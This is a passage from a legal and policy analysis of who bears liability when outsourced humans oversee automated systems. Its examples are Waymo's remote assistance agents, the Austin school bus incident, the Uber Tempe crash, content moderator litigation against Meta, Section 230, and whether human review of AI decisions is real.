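Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has a pool of remote assistance agents who answer questions sent by a car's software when it encounters an ambiguous situation. An agent certified for that type of question replies and returns to the pool. Nobody watches the cars and waits to intervene. Waymo told Senator Markey in its letter of 17 February 2026 that the software usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean. In others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. The software can use the advice, delay acting on it or reject it.

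A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates a car from somewhere else in real time. Tesla allows this at low speed as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent in the United States prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February it had never used the tool outside training. In the blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo wrote that its service "does not rely on remote drivers".

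Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, thinks the line is less clear. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person can count as a driver by supplying a single input, even without an accelerator to press. On this view, a Waymo car that asks for help may briefly become a car that needs human supervision, then go back to driving itself.

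A court might hesitate to call someone a driver for answering one question, since that person cannot brake and isn't watching the traffic. But only some duties depend on being a driver, so a helper whose careless answer sends a car towards children can still be negligent.

### Waymo's agents in the Philippines

Waymo revealed at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of its agents work in the Philippines. Two days later, CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed whether the agents were employees or contractors, and that a search of Philippine trade records had found no registered Waymo entity. The letter to Markey mentioned vendor partners under "direct Waymo supervision", which suggests that the vendors employ these agents, but Waymo did not say so explicitly or name the vendors.

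About 70 agents are on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Roughly half are in two Philippine cities and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. Only the American centres have an Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing.

The overseas agents need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and fairly good English. All agents attend classes, shadow experienced colleagues and practise on recordings of real events. They must pass a test for each type of request before they answer live requests of that type, and they must recertify every six months. Waymo measures the accuracy and speed of their answers. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and needs further training to regain it.

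The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for the overseas ones. These figures exclude the time the agent spends on the question.

In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD (not TÜV Rheinland, the company in the breast implant cases) audited the programme and spent several days at one of the centres. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that its policies and practices followed the industry's best-practice guide. A court could treat that as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. Since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, American courts have accepted that a whole industry's usual practice can be careless. An audit of training and procedures also can't establish how often agents get a particular type of question wrong.

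### What the senator's office found

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and none would disclose how often its helpers intervene. Waymo was the only one with helpers overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of helpers lacked a US driving licence. The office also criticised the variation in average delays, which ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. It acknowledged that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. It cites research that suggests a danger at 300 milliseconds, but that research is about remote driving.

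Waymo had already addressed some of these points in its letter. It teaches overseas agents the local road rules. It also argued that network quality matters more than distance, since its two American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The senator's office replied that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer. That objection seems weak, because an extra tenth of a second probably makes little difference to a car that has stopped and is waiting for an answer.

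The missing figures on interventions matter more, because anyone judging whether Waymo had enough agents on duty would need the number of requests. Waymo called the figures a trade secret. It also said the raw number is a poor measure of how well its software drives, which may be true.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo said at the time that the dark traffic lights had caused a surge of requests for confirmation, which created a backlog. If such a backlog delayed an ambulance and a patient died, the family could argue that Waymo had too few people on duty, without showing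 that any agent had made a mistake.

Senator Markey had also asked for details of crashes and near misses to which remote assistance had contributed. Waymo said these were confidential and declined to provide them in a letter that might become public. As a result, most of what outsiders know about a helper's mistake comes from federal investigators. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to investigate the industry's practices, and was working on legislation.

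### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used video to work out what happened next and gives its preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

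An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

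The NTSB did not explain why the agent gave that answer or name the agent's employer. Waymo's letter mentions vendors only in connection with overseas agents, so there is no evidence that this agent was outsourced. The senator's office wondered whether the agent had a US driving licence, but the staff for whom Waymo accepts foreign licences are in the Philippines. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the risks of using overseas vendors.

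The school bus incident is more informative about Waymo's assurance that the software can reject bad advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But the software sent the agent a question about the bus because it could not read the signals reliably, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo could have programmed the car to check with a second agent before passing anything that might be a school bus, though the car would then sometimes wait unnecessarily.

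Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The problem continued, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the NTSB was investigating another Austin incident, from 25 March. In November, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, according to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

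NHTSA says the defect could make a car pass a school bus after slowing down or stopping. If some cars did this without bad advice, an injured child's lawyer could argue both that the software was defective and that the agent was careless. The NTSB may say more about the agent in its final report, which Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected to take 12 to 24 months. That would mean 2027 or early 2028.

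In other accidents, the helper has no chance to prevent the harm. A Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked from 17 miles an hour but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that an agent in Novi called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. An agent who did either badly might be responsible for worsening an injury, but not for the collision.

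### The safety driver in Tempe

Prosecutors brought a criminal case against Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver of an Uber self-driving test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Vasquez was in the driving seat when the car hit Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road on the night of 18 March 2018. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* covers this crash and others.

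The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had recently reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up too late. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works.

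In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Does the nearest human take the blame?

People in Vasquez's position can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected, the pilots had to fly with instruments that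 gave them confusing information, and much of the public blame fell on them.

Tempe fits this idea only in part. Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal punishment, although Uber's decisions had made the crash more likely. But she had more control than the idea assumes, since she could have braked and watching the road was her job. Her conviction is easier to defend than the lack of consequences for those who chose to test the cars with one driver and little supervision. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so the driver took the criminal blame but did not have to pay for the family's loss.

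The Novi agent had much less control than Vasquez, so Elish's theory would seem to fit the agent better. Yet the federal inquiries have focused on Waymo, and the public doesn't know who the agent is. One reason may be that nobody was hurt. Another is that Waymo has said publicly that its software makes the final decision, so it would be awkward for the company to put all the blame on the person who advised it. The theory may better describe what happens inside the company. Under Waymo's rules, an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification, even if the question was badly worded or the picture was unclear.

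### Whom the statutes make answerable

Some laws specify who is responsible when nobody is at the wheel. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator under traffic law while the system is engaged. The police would therefore hold Waymo, rather than someone in Michigan, responsible for passing the bus in Austin.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving car must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. If nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator is also responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Remote assistance would normally be part of the operator's job. The operator could presumably pay a vendor to provide the staff, but it would still hold the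 licence and answer to the regulator, which can fine it. Companies that hide or falsify safety information commit a crime, and their senior managers may be guilty too.

The Act also protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. This immunity doesn't cover a remote helper, although someone who only answers questions may not be driving. Under the Act, a car doesn't count as driving itself if it relies on a person watching it and ready to intervene immediately, so a company couldn't use remote staff as safety drivers and still call the car self-driving.

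An injured pedestrian in Britain wouldn't have to work out which of these people was careless. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an automated car's insurer pays for injuries the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the software developer or a vendor whose agent gave a bad answer. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full 2024 scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

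California has no comparable insurance rule, but its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed new regulations in April 2026. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a "manufacturer" that provides remote support must meet the requirements for remote staff. The term includes companies like Waymo that fit their technology to other firms' cars. The manufacturer must train and certify the staff, who must hold a driving licence and be able to immobilise a car. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence is acceptable.

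These duties do not depend on who employs the helper. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* uses the word "designee" for anyone the manufacturer authorises to provide remote support, which seems to include a vendor's agent. The regulations also make Koopman's argument harder to use in California. They define a remote assistant as someone who provides information or advice, and a remote driver as someone who performs any of the driving in real time. The DMV aligned these definitions with an engineering standard after companies objected to its draft, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

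Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the company must prove it can pay damages through insurance, a surety bond or its own resources. State law sets the required amount at $5 million. Victims are therefore better protected than in the running case, where the vendor could pay only $500,000, though one serious accident can cost more than $5 million.

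The penalties for bad driving are weaker. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to give the company a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The California State Assembly points out that the notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would get a fine and might eventually lose their licence. The company has to send the notice to the DMV, but the police don't.

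The DMV's power over permits is a stronger threat. Before April, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also limit a fleet's size, area or hours. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports one such restriction. Waymo loses business when it can't use freeways, whether or not anyone sues, so it has a reason to fix the problem, but the restriction doesn't compensate anyone who was injured.

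### If the agent had worked for a vendor

Suppose a vendor's agent in the Philippines had given the same wrong answer about a bus in California, and the car had hit a child. The family could sue Waymo over the software without mentioning the agent. If they also relied on the agent's mistake, Waymo might argue that the vendor was an independent contractor.

Waymo's letter would help the family argue that the company retained control over the agents' work. Waymo trains the agents, certifies them for each task, decides which questions its cars send them, and can take an agent off live work. This direct supervision goes well beyond a right to inspect the vendor's results occasionally.

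The family would still have to show that Waymo had used this control badly. They would want to know what the agent saw, how long the answer took and whether Waymo had pushed for faster answers. They would have a good case if the picture was taken before the bus's lights came on, or if agents had often got the same question wrong. Their case would be weaker if the picture was clear and the agent had simply been careless. They would then need to show that Waymo was vicariously liable, and Waymo could point to the vendor's supervisors, who help the agents in real time, as some evidence that the vendor was in charge.

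A non-delegable duty would avoid that difficulty. In *Eli v. Murphy* (1952), the California Supreme Court held that a trucking company licensed to carry goods for the public was liable for the negligence of an independent contractor who drove for it. Like that company, a robotaxi company needs the state's permission to do business, and its vehicles could seriously injure other people on the road. Waymo could object that the contractor in *Eli* was driving, whereas its vendor's agents only give advice. This objection would have some force if the software had ignored the agent, but not much if the car had stopped for the bus and moved only after the agent answered.

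Waymo could then try to recover the damages from the vendor, which it has not named. The amount it could recover would depend on their contract, which Waymo has not published.

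## What have courts decided about outsourced content moderation?

Content moderation has probably led to more lawsuits than any other kind of outsourced oversight. Vendors' staff judge posts, often ones that a platform's software has flagged. Some moderators have sued because the work made them ill or because they lost their jobs. Some outsiders have sued platforms for leaving up posts they blame for violence. Courts have said much more about outsourcing in the moderators' cases, but most of those rulings settle only preliminary points.

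### Moderators against Meta in Kenya

In February 2019, a South African named Daniel Motaung signed a contract with Sama, an outsourcing company, to moderate Facebook posts in Nairobi for 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $600 at the time. He lost the job, and in 2022 he sued Sama and two Meta companies over poor working conditions and violations of his constitutional rights.

Meta asked Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court to remove it from the case. The company argued that it neither resided nor traded in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution didn't apply to it, and that it had no contract with Motaung. He replied that Meta had assigned and supervised his work and supplied his tools.

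Justice Jacob Gakeri refused Meta's request in February 2023, but his ruling was narrow. In Kenya Law's *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), he observed that Sama had evidently employed Motaung, and that the court would need evidence to decide whether Meta had too. He was not yet satisfied that the court had jurisdiction over Meta, because Motaung had not obtained permission to serve the court papers abroad. He gave Motaung a chance to correct this.

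By then, Sama was leaving content moderation. On 10 January 2023, its managers told the moderators that Meta did not want to renew its contract and that they would all lose their jobs. Meta turned to another vendor, Majorel. In March, a group of moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel. They alleged that the 260 redundancies were a sham and were retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit, and that Majorel had agreed not to hire anyone who had worked through Sama.

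The court's next ruling, Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), lists 183 petitioners in its heading, though the Court of Appeal's numbering later implied 184 and Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* gave 185. They claim 50 million shillings each (roughly $370,000 at the time) under the three largest heads of damages. They also want lifelong treatment for any mental illness the work caused, and for Meta's vendors in Nairobi to provide the same psychological support as Meta's own offices in California and Dublin.

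In that April 2023 ruling, Justice Nduma Nderi dismissed Meta's objections to jurisdiction. The moderators said the violations had happened in Kenya, and he thought it made no difference whether the workplace was physical or virtual. He added that someone who controls other people can violate their constitutional rights even without a contract with them. That could matter a great deal to outsourced workers, but he left for trial the question of whether Meta had controlled or employed these moderators.

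Justice Byram Ongaya went further in June 2023, finding that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was merely its agent (Kenya Law, *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*, 2023). In his view, Meta owned the work and provided the digital workspace where the moderators did it. Meta also set the policies, supervised the moderators through software and used the software's measurements to work out their pay. Sama had recruited and trained them, given them an office and handled personnel matters.

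This interim ruling was meant only to protect the moderators until the trial. Ongaya stopped the redundancies, extended contracts that were about to expire and ordered Meta and Sama to provide proper medical care instead of "wellness counselling". He had little evidence from the companies because he had struck out sworn statements from Meta and Majorel over formal defects and nobody had shown him the outsourcing contract.

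Foxglove (2023), a British group that supports the moderators, wrote that the ruling could "blow a hole in this entire model" if the court confirmed it at trial. Settlement talks collapsed that October. In December, the court refused to hold Meta in contempt, according to Conflict of Laws. DW reported that Foxglove's director told Reuters the June ruling was still the most important one.

### What the Court of Appeal decided in 2024

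On 20 September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled partly for each side in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024). It dismissed Meta's appeals on jurisdiction in both cases. Meta's lawyer had argued that the company had no real or virtual presence in Kenya. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, pointed out that Meta earned money from Kenyan users and paid the country's digital service tax. The judges held that only a full hearing could settle such questions, including who had employed the moderators.

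In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), the same three judges set aside Ongaya's ruling "in its entirety", along with all his orders. They thought he had in effect issued a final judgment before anyone had tested the evidence.

Meta had argued in that appeal that the moderators' contracts clearly named Sama as the employer. It said it had played no part in recruiting them and had no power to change their contracts or stop Sama from ending them. Sama accepted that it was the employer and said it was only a service provider to Meta. It also complained that Ongaya had extended the contracts even though Sama had left the moderation business, and that the moderators had produced only one medical report, which recorded insomnia. Majorel said that the orders had kept it from doing the work, so it had made more than 200 of its staff redundant.

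The Court of Appeal left open whether Meta was the employer, but Ongaya's finding that it was has had no legal force since September 2024. His reasoning is still respectable, because setting the rules, measuring the work and calculating the pay are more than a customer usually does for a contractor's staff. The trial judge could reach the same conclusion after hearing Meta's evidence.

Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed his decisions without giving a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). No ruling seems to have followed. Thirty other former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. They are seeking 120 million each, more than twice what the earlier group is claiming under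 its main heads of damages.

In November, The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, asked for compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) summarises its complaint that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their work stays out of reach.

### Why American moderators argue something different

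The Kenyan moderators want the court to find that Meta employed them, but an American moderator with a psychological injury may prefer the opposite finding. In most US states, employees injured at work receive workers' compensation without having to prove fault, and in exchange they usually can't sue their employer for negligence. A platform that employs a moderator can use this rule as a defence. American moderators have therefore tended to accept that the vendor employed them and to sue the platform for its own negligence.

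Selena Scola, who moderated posts at Facebook's offices in California through a staffing company, sued Facebook in 2018 after developing post-traumatic stress disorder. Her lawyers argued that Facebook had kept control over the safety of the work and used that control negligently. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case on behalf of about 11,250 current and former moderators in four states. Each would get at least $1,000, and those with diagnosed conditions could get much more. The settlement averaged about $4,600 per moderator before lawyers' fees.

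Facebook also agreed to require its vendors to provide counselling, and to give moderators viewing options such as muted sound and black-and-white video. It could hardly have promised this without some power over working conditions at its vendors. But it did not admit liability, and because the case settled, no court decided whether Facebook had been negligent. YouTube later settled a similar claim for about $4.3 million, so that case set no precedent either.

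Two moderators who had reviewed TikTok videos through vendors sued TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in 2022. They alleged that ByteDance set demanding quotas and controlled the software they used, but did too little to reduce their exposure to disturbing videos. The case does not seem to have produced a final judgment on ByteDance's liability.

California law makes these claims difficult. In *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993) and later cases, the California Supreme Court held that a contractor's injured employees usually cannot sue the hirer, because workers' compensation already covers them. They can sue if the hirer retained control over the work and its use of that control contributed to the injury in a way that went beyond the contractor's own mistakes. The exception is narrow. In *Sandoval v. Qualcomm* (2021), Qualcomm's contractor brought a man to Qualcomm's plant to help with an inspection,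 and a live circuit severely burned him. A jury found in his favor, but the court overturned the verdict.

A moderator's best evidence would be something the platform did itself. If ByteDance's software required moderators to watch videos at full size with the sound on, and its quotas left no time for breaks, those were ByteDance's choices. If the vendor could have turned on a blurring tool but failed to, ByteDance would have a good defence.

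The *Privette* rule restricts suits by people who work for contractors, not by members of the public whom contractors injure. In California, the patient who received the tenfold dose would therefore have an easier time suing the clinic chain over its quota than a reviewer who had a breakdown because of it.

### Spain and Ireland

A Spanish court is considering a dispute much like the one in Nairobi. Telus, a Canadian company, had moderated posts for Meta in Barcelona since 2018. When Meta ended the contract in 2025, Telus dismissed 2,062 workers under a package it had agreed with the main unions. A smaller union, FIST, sued both companies and asked the court to cancel the redundancies.

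FIST alleges that the redundancies were retaliation. According to its lawsuit, more than half of the workers had already taken legal action because their pay depended on the language they worked in, and some had complained of psychological harm. FIST also argues that Meta and Telus formed a "corporate network". At the hearing on 15 September 2026, Meta's lawyer called the relationship with Telus's local company "purely commercial", and both companies said the redundancies had economic causes. The court did not say when it would decide, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

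This type of case keeps coming up because, when a hirer ends a contract soon after a vendor's staff complain, the vendor can truthfully say that it has no more work for them, and the hirer that it dismissed nobody. To prove retaliation, the workers need evidence of why the hirer ended the contract, which usually only the hirer has.

In January 2024, a Barcelona labour court classified a moderator's mental illness as a workplace accident, which affects the benefits a sick employee receives. The ruling helps other moderators prove that the work can cause such an illness, but it doesn't establish that Meta must pay for it.

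Chris Gray, a former moderator, sued Facebook (now Meta) and the recruitment company CPL in the Irish High Court in 2019, and other moderators brought similar claims. Those cases do not appear to have produced a judgment on whether Meta is liable for injuries to a vendor's staff.

### The murder of Meareg Amare

The main case brought by outsiders is also in Kenya. It concerns the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia, during the war in the Tigray region. In October 2021, a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government. Other users called him a snake and urged people to act quickly. On 3 November, about three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

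His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. The other plaintiffs are Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who had been falsely accused in posts of working for the same group, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that litigates constitutional cases. They allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hateful posts during the war.

Meta objected that it wasn't registered in Kenya and that the dispute came under Facebook's terms of service, which require users to sue in the United States. The High Court rejected these objections because Facebook posts were going through Sama's review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners sued, as Gathimba explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026). Meta told the court that Sama had stopped the work in March 2023, but this was three months after the petitioners filed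 their case.

A company that hires reviewers abroad may therefore have to defend itself in the country where they work, even against people who live elsewhere. Meta would have had a stronger objection if Sama had closed the centre a few months before the petition. The ruling is only about jurisdiction, though. The High Court has not found that Sama made any mistakes, or that Meta is responsible for them.

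The petitioners may not need to show that a reviewer was careless, since their main complaint is about how Meta designed and ran Facebook. Gathimba writes that the company preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals might have lowered its user engagement figures. Ethiopian organisations that Meta had recruited to report dangerous posts also complained that it was slow to respond. If the petitioners prove these claims, they can blame Meta for its own decisions, much as the families in the Tumbler Ridge cases blame OpenAI's managers. They will still have to show that the posts helped cause the murder and that faster action would probably have prevented it.

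The High Court also decided that the case raised questions important enough for a larger panel of judges. The case is still far from a final judgment. The hearing listed for 12 November 2026 was about Meta's objections to the petitioners' request to add new evidence, so it could not settle whether Meta was liable.

### How Section 230 blocks most American claims

Abrham Meareg would probably lose in the United States, where Facebook's terms would have required him to sue. Under Section 230 of the Communications Act, added in 1996, courts may not treat the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A platform can use this defence if the harmful post came from a user and the claim is really about the platform's decision to publish it or leave it up.

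In the leading case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous AOL user had advertised T-shirts with jokes about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received death threats and complained to AOL, but it was slow to remove the advertisements and new ones kept appearing. A federal appeal court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the problem, because deciding whether to remove a post is part of a publisher's job.

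Section 230 usually also defeats claims against a platform over a careless outsourced moderator. If a vendor's reviewer clears a post that threatens a named person, and a reader then attacks that person, the victim's claim against the platform is still that it should have removed someone else's post. The court can therefore dismiss the claim without asking who employed the reviewer. The vendor might argue that Section 230 covers it too, since the law also protects some companies that provide tools for screening content. If that argument failed, the victim would still have to show that the vendor owed a duty of care to strangers.

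Section 230 can also defeat a claim of negligent undertaking. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs and her work contact details. A Yahoo executive told her that she would personally make sure the right department dealt with the profiles, but they stayed up for about two more months. The appeals court rejected the claim that Yahoo had carelessly carried out a service it had undertaken, because removing profiles is something publishers do, but it allowed her to argue that Yahoo had made a binding promise. Someone who received a specific promise from a platform may therefore have a claim, but most people harmed by a post that moderators missed never received one.

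Courts are more divided over whether Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms. The US Supreme Court avoided the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeal court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's own recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. Another federal appeal court held that Section 230 barred her claim.

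In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it screened its message boards, so a company that screened nothing might have been safer in court. Congress removed this disincentive to moderate by passing Section 230. The objection is that a platform now faces little liability if it pays for moderation that hardly works.

Companies that sell AI systems probably can't rely on the same protection. Section 230 covers information that someone else provided, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. In the running case, the agent proposed the tenfold dose, so the clinic chain probably couldn't use Section 230 even if the reviewer's job closely resembled a moderator's. American rulings about posts that moderators missed are therefore a poor guide to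 who pays when a reviewer misses an AI's mistake.

### Clause 10 of Kenya's Business Laws Bill

Kenya's parliament may settle the dispute about outsourced workers before its courts do. Clause 10 of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024 would redefine "employee" and "employer" in the Employment Act. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, says this would recognise remote workers, especially those in outsourcing. He told members that the current Act assumes a physical workplace, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026).

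Opponents think the clause would mainly protect foreign technology companies. They say only the outsourcing firm would be liable to the workers, even if the technology company supplied their tools, managed the operation and benefited from the work (Wanjiku, 2025, *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law*). Both descriptions could be accurate, since a law can give remote workers the rights of employees while making the outsourcing firm their only employer.

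There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Workers would know whom to sue, and vendors would know to insure against claims and charge for it. Foreign companies might also bring more jobs to Kenya if they didn't risk becoming the employer of thousands of people they had never hired. Gathimba thinks the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has effectively put it on Meta's side.

The argument against this rule is that a vendor may depend on one large customer and have little money left when that customer leaves. The rule would also make vendors liable for conditions they don't control. If Meta set a pace of work that made moderators ill, the vendor would have to pay even if it couldn't change the pace. The vendor could ask Meta for an indemnity, but if it needs the contract, it may be unable to insist.

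Some critics want the bill changed rather than defeated. Frida Mwangi, who chairs the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, called it a good bill that neglects the employees of outsourcing firms, as Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (2026). A group of digital workers asked the High Court to stop the bill, arguing that the Senate had passed it without properly consulting the public. In June 2026, Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed their petition as premature because the bill was not yet law.

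In early July, the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly, which planned to resume the debate on 28 July. The bill still needed the Assembly's approval and the president's assent. If it passes, it may not end the moderators' existing cases, because courts generally presume that new laws don't apply to past events. The moderators also rely on the constitution, which an ordinary Act cannot override, and Nderi has said that they don't need a contract with Meta for that part of their claim. Opponents describe clause 10 as being about workers, so it shouldn't affect Abrham Meareg's petition.

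### Could an injured outsider use an employment ruling?

If the Kenyan court finds after a full trial that Meta employed the moderators in Nairobi, an outsider harmed by a moderator's carelessness could argue that Meta is vicariously liable. The trial might also produce documents about how Meta supervised the moderators, which would help show that it retained control over their work.

That would remove only one obstacle. The outsider would still have to prove that the moderator or Meta owed them a duty of care and that removing the post would have prevented the harm. A labour court doesn't have to consider either question, and its definition of an employer may differ from the test for vicarious liability.

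Even if a court found that Meta did not employ the moderators, Meta could still face claims for its own negligence or for breach of a non-delegable duty, because those claims don't depend on who the employer was.

The reviewers in the running case might sue the clinic chain and win a final judgment that it employed them. In California, the patient could then ask the court to stop the chain from disputing that point again, if the chain had had a fair chance to contest it and the legal test was the same. In England, the patient would normally have to prove the employment relationship independently, because under *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943) a civil court's findings are generally inadmissible as evidence in a later case between different parties.

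A settlement like Facebook's would not help the patient in this way in either place, because no judge decided anything about employment or control. An interim finding that a higher court had set aside, such as Ongaya's, would not either. The documents and witnesses from the reviewers' case might be more useful to the patient, especially a manager who had admitted under oath that the chain knew how little time each approval took.

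## How much outsourced human review is real?

Human review of an AI's decisions is nominal if it exists on paper but seldom changes an outcome. For the review to be real, the reviewer needs four things:

- enough time to examine the case, including the occasional difficult one
- the information needed to judge the output, such as the patient's previous dose
- the competence to recognise a mistake, which may include knowing the right language
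- the authority to change the outcome without being punished for it.

A reviewer who lacks any one of these may be of little use. Even with five minutes per prescription, a pharmacist could approve the tenfold dose in the running case if the screen hid the previous dose. A reviewer who spots the error but loses pay for every rejection may also approve the dose.

A reviewer's place in the process doesn't show whether the review is real. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong. The reviewer in the running case was fully in the loop but had only eight seconds to review the decision.

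### Moderators' time and accuracy

Outsiders know more about content moderators than about any other outsourced reviewers. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) includes an interview with an Ethiopian former science teacher, given the pseudonym Wabe, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama. He earned less than $2 an hour and reviewed hundreds of items in an eight-hour shift, with 60 to 70 seconds to judge each one. At 65 seconds per item, he could review about 440 in a shift without breaks.

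A minute is plenty for an obvious nude photograph but very little for a long video, or for a post whose meaning depends on a local political dispute. The pace also left no time to recover from distressing material. In January 2022, Wabe recognised friends from home among the victims in a video of a massacre. He asked for a five-minute break, and his supervisor refused. This is one man's account, and other teams may have had more time.

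Vendors also score their moderators. In 2019, the journalist Casey Newton reported in *The Verge* that Facebook wanted moderators at a Cognizant office in Phoenix, Arizona, to reach 95% accuracy. Auditors rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions and counted a decision as correct if they agreed with it. As one worker pointed out, if the moderator and the auditor both wrongly left up an advertisement for heroin, the moderator still got credit. The score measures how often moderators agree with their auditors, which is useful for consistency but isn't quite the same as how often they are right.

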